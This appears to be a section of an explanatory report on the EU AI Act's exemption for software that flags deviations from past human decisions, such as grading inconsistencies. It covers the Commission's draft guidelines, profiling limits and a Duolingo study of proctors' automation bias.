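OpenAI can change how Codex treats a user's unexpected edits by rewriting a few lines of instructions. Developers who sell software to schools, employers or benefit offices in the European Union will have less freedom to choose how it treats deviations, because EU law regulates software less strictly if it only points out unusual decisions and leaves people to review them. In this section, a deviation is a completed human decision that differs from the pattern of earlier decisions.

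The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and sets strict requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, public benefits, law enforcement and the courts. The list includes software that evaluates what students have learned. Companies may still sell such software, but they must meet requirements on accuracy, risk and human oversight.

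Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems on the ground that they don't materially influence decisions. Point (c) covers software meant to detect "decision-making patterns or deviations from prior decision-making patterns". The provider (the company that puts the software on the market) must not intend it to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Recital 53, in the Act's preamble, gives the example of software that checks a teacher's finished grades against the teacher's usual pattern and flags possible inconsistencies.

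### What the software may do

Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission reads point (c) narrowly and sets three limits:

- The person must have finished the assessment, including every necessary step.
- The software may only compare the result with past decisions afterwards. It must not infer criteria from those decisions and use them to propose a new assessment.
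- Before the comparison changes anything, a person must carry out a meaningful and comprehensive review. The reviewer has to consider what went into the original assessment as well as the software's output.

The reviewer needs information about the discrepancy as well as a flag. Suppose a teacher gives an essay 55 out of 100 after giving 12 similar essays an average of 70. The table shows how the draft would apply to five hypothetical tools.

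| What the tool does | Exempt under point (c)? |
|---|---|
| Flags the finished grade and shows the 12 essays, so that the teacher can reread everything and decide | Probably |
| Shows the teacher's usual grades while she is still marking | No, because she hasn't finished the assessment |
| Works out what she has rewarded in the past and proposes 70 | No, because this is a new assessment |
| Changes the grade to 70 unless she objects | No, because the change needs no review |
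| Rates her reliability as a grader | No, because this is profiling |

The Commission gives the example of software that searches officials' completed eligibility checks for departures from similar past cases. An official or a quality controller then decides whether a discrepancy matters.

Having a person sign off on the output doesn't by itself qualify a system for the exemption. A company also can't qualify by splitting a grading system into one module that flags grades and another that proposes them, because the Commission treats components that jointly influence a decision as one system. The exemption doesn't cover AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

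Providers judge for themselves whether point (c) applies. The Commission said in May 2026 that they must document their reasoning before selling the software and must register it in an EU database. Authorities can later order corrections, and can fine a provider that misclassified its software to avoid the rules.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification under the AI Act on 19 May 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives 23 July as the deadline for comments and warns that the Article 6(3) exemptions could be narrower than many providers expect. The Commission had apparently not adopted a final version by 12 November, when Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026)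 still called the guidance a draft. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

The rules for Annex III systems will apply from 2 December 2027, according to a timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) that was last updated in October 2026. That is 16 months later than lawmakers first planned. They chose a fixed date rather than waiting for technical standards, so Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension.

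### Evaluating the person who made the decision

An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it otherwise fits point (c). EU data-protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. The European Commission gives the example of software that looks for departures from a company's past recruitment decisions and also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who interview candidates. The comparison alone could qualify for the exemption, but the software is high-risk because it also profiles the recruiters.

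This restricts the use of a person's track record, one of the main kinds of evidence for telling error from expertise. Singh and colleagues want to give more weight to overrides by skilled clinicians. A grading tool built on that idea might raise fewer flags for teachers whose past deviations had proved sound, but it would then be evaluating their reliability, which would make it high-risk. To stay exempt, a tool has to treat an unusual grade the same way whether the teacher is excellent or careless. The loss may be small, since the bail study found that estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to use. The restriction also gives staff some protection against performance monitoring presented as quality control.

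The recital's example comes close to profiling. To compare a teacher's new grades with her old ones, software has to process data about her behaviour at work. The software presumably stays exempt if it evaluates the grades and not the teacher, but a head teacher could learn a good deal about her from a report that 40 of her last 100 grades were inconsistent. The Commission's examples don't show how much a tool could report before it would be profiling her. A tool that used a student's earlier results to predict the next grade would raise a similar problem, because it would be evaluating the student.

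### Consistency and correctness

Point (c) favours inquiry over correction, which suits decisions such as grades. A school can usually change a grade later, and the teacher can answer when she has time, so asking her about it causes little disruption. Because she decides before she sees the comparison, her grade is also independent evidence of what she saw in the essay. But waiting until a decision is finished can make people reluctant to reopen it, as Penda's clinicians were once they had explained a plan to the patient.

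Using past decisions as the standard is harder to defend. It works well for slips, such as when a teacher types 48 instead of 84, because the grade will probably stand out. But mistakes that she makes consistently become part of the pattern, so the method works badly for them.

Suppose a teacher has for years given students who write in a regional dialect ten points too few. This year she notices the habit and grades 20 of these students fairly. Software that compares their essays with similar ones from earlier years could flag all 20 grades, although it would have passed the unfair ones. Similarly, a model trained on records in which doctors often prescribed too low a dose of anticoagulants could flag the correct doses and pass the low ones.

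The marking scheme would be a better standard for comparison, but software that applied it to the essay would be making its own assessment, which point (c) doesn't allow. A separate exemption, for software that improves finished human work, might cover a tool that finds contradictions, such as marks that don't add up to the total. The Commission says this exemption doesn't cover a tool that produces a substantially different result.

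The Act makes it easier to sell software that checks whether grades are consistent than software that checks whether they are right. Lawmakers have a reasonable motive, because a program that grades essays badly could harm many students, while a consistency check only prompts teachers to review their own grading. But a school can't treat a lack of flags as evidence that its grades are fair. The reviewer also has to notice when the teacher's earlier grading pattern was wrong, which requires going back to the essay and the marking scheme.

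### Exam proctors and invented alerts

The Commission accepts that a flag is useless if it influences no one, and it allows the comparison to inform a review that changes the original decision. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it. The information that has to accompany a flag could make this worse. A teacher who reads that similar essays averaged 70 has in effect received a suggested grade, even if the software never proposes one. It would be safer for her to mark the essay again before she sees the earlier grades.

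*Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (Lee, 2026), a talk by an engineer on the Duolingo English Test, describes an experiment on this bias. People take the test at home, and universities use the results in admissions. Software looks for signs of cheating, and human proctors review the recordings and the software's alerts. One kind of alert is for copy-typing, which means transcribing a text instead of composing an answer. The software detects it from keystroke rhythm.

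In *When Machines Mislead*, a study published in October 2025, Duolingo's researchers attached invented copy-typing alerts to specific moments in past sessions where nobody had cheated. They gave the sessions to proctors as ordinary work, but the proctors' decisions had no effect on anyone's test results. The proctors upheld half of the invented alerts, although they consistently scored above 90% on the company's accuracy checks.

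The researchers then changed the instructions but not the software or the screen. The new guidelines described an alert as preliminary and required proctors to find independent evidence in the video before upholding it.

| Kind of alert | Rejected under the old instructions | Rejected under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | 50% | 71% |
| Genuine | 9% | 13% |

The proctors seem to have become better at telling genuine alerts from invented ones, not just more sceptical. If they had rejected a random 42% of the alerts they used to uphold, rejections of invented alerts would still have risen from 50% to 71%. But rejections of genuine alerts would have risen from 9% to about 47%, rather than the actual 13%.

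Whether the new instructions reduce total errors depends on how many alerts are false. The next table shows how many false alerts would be upheld and how many genuine ones rejected out of 1,000 alerts, based on the study's rates.

| False alerts among 1,000 | Wrong decisions, old instructions | Wrong decisions, new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 131 | 146 |
| 200 | 172 | 162 |
| 500 | 295 | 210 |

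If the two errors are equally bad, the new instructions help only when more than 16% of alerts are false. If accusing an honest person is five times as bad as missing a cheat, they help in all three rows. An exam that can affect someone's university place or visa probably justifies a similar weighting.

The evidence has some weaknesses. The researchers ran the two versions one after the other and didn't randomly assign proctors to them, so something else may have changed in between. They also attached the invented alerts to sessions the software had originally passed. Real false alarms come from typing that does look odd, so proctors may find them harder to reject.

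Still, the result supports the Commission's demand that reviewers return to the original evidence. It also shows that instructing them to do so is not enough, since proctors who received this instruction still upheld 29% of the invented alerts. Lee cites a Wharton business school study in which people answering reasoning questions followed an AI assistant about 80% of the time when they consulted it and it was wrong.

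The questions a reviewer answers matter as well. Duolingo's software also looks for headphones and can detect a hearing aid. If the only question is whether to flag the session, a fair proctor answers no, and the system may record this as a detection error. Lee recommends asking separately whether the software identified the object correctly and whether the person broke a rule. A grading tool also needs separate questions, because a teacher may agree that a grade departs from her usual pattern and still think it is right. With a single yes-or-no answer, the school couldn't tell a justified deviation from a false alarm.

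### Overriding a high-risk system

Article 14 of the Act covers the reverse situation, in which a person disagrees with a high-risk system. Providers must design the system so that its overseers can disregard, override or reverse its output, decline to use it in a particular case, and stop it. They must also be able to understand its limits and remain aware of automation bias. Overseers can therefore overrule the system, but the article doesn't specify when they should, and those who trust the output too much may never do so.

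Software that qualifies under point (c) is exempt from all the duties for high-risk systems, including the specific duty in Article 14 to guard against automation bias. However, the exemption depends on a person reviewing each flag properly. A school that buys such a tool could check whether its teachers do this by adding a few invented flags to old, correctly graded essays and counting how many the teachers uphold.
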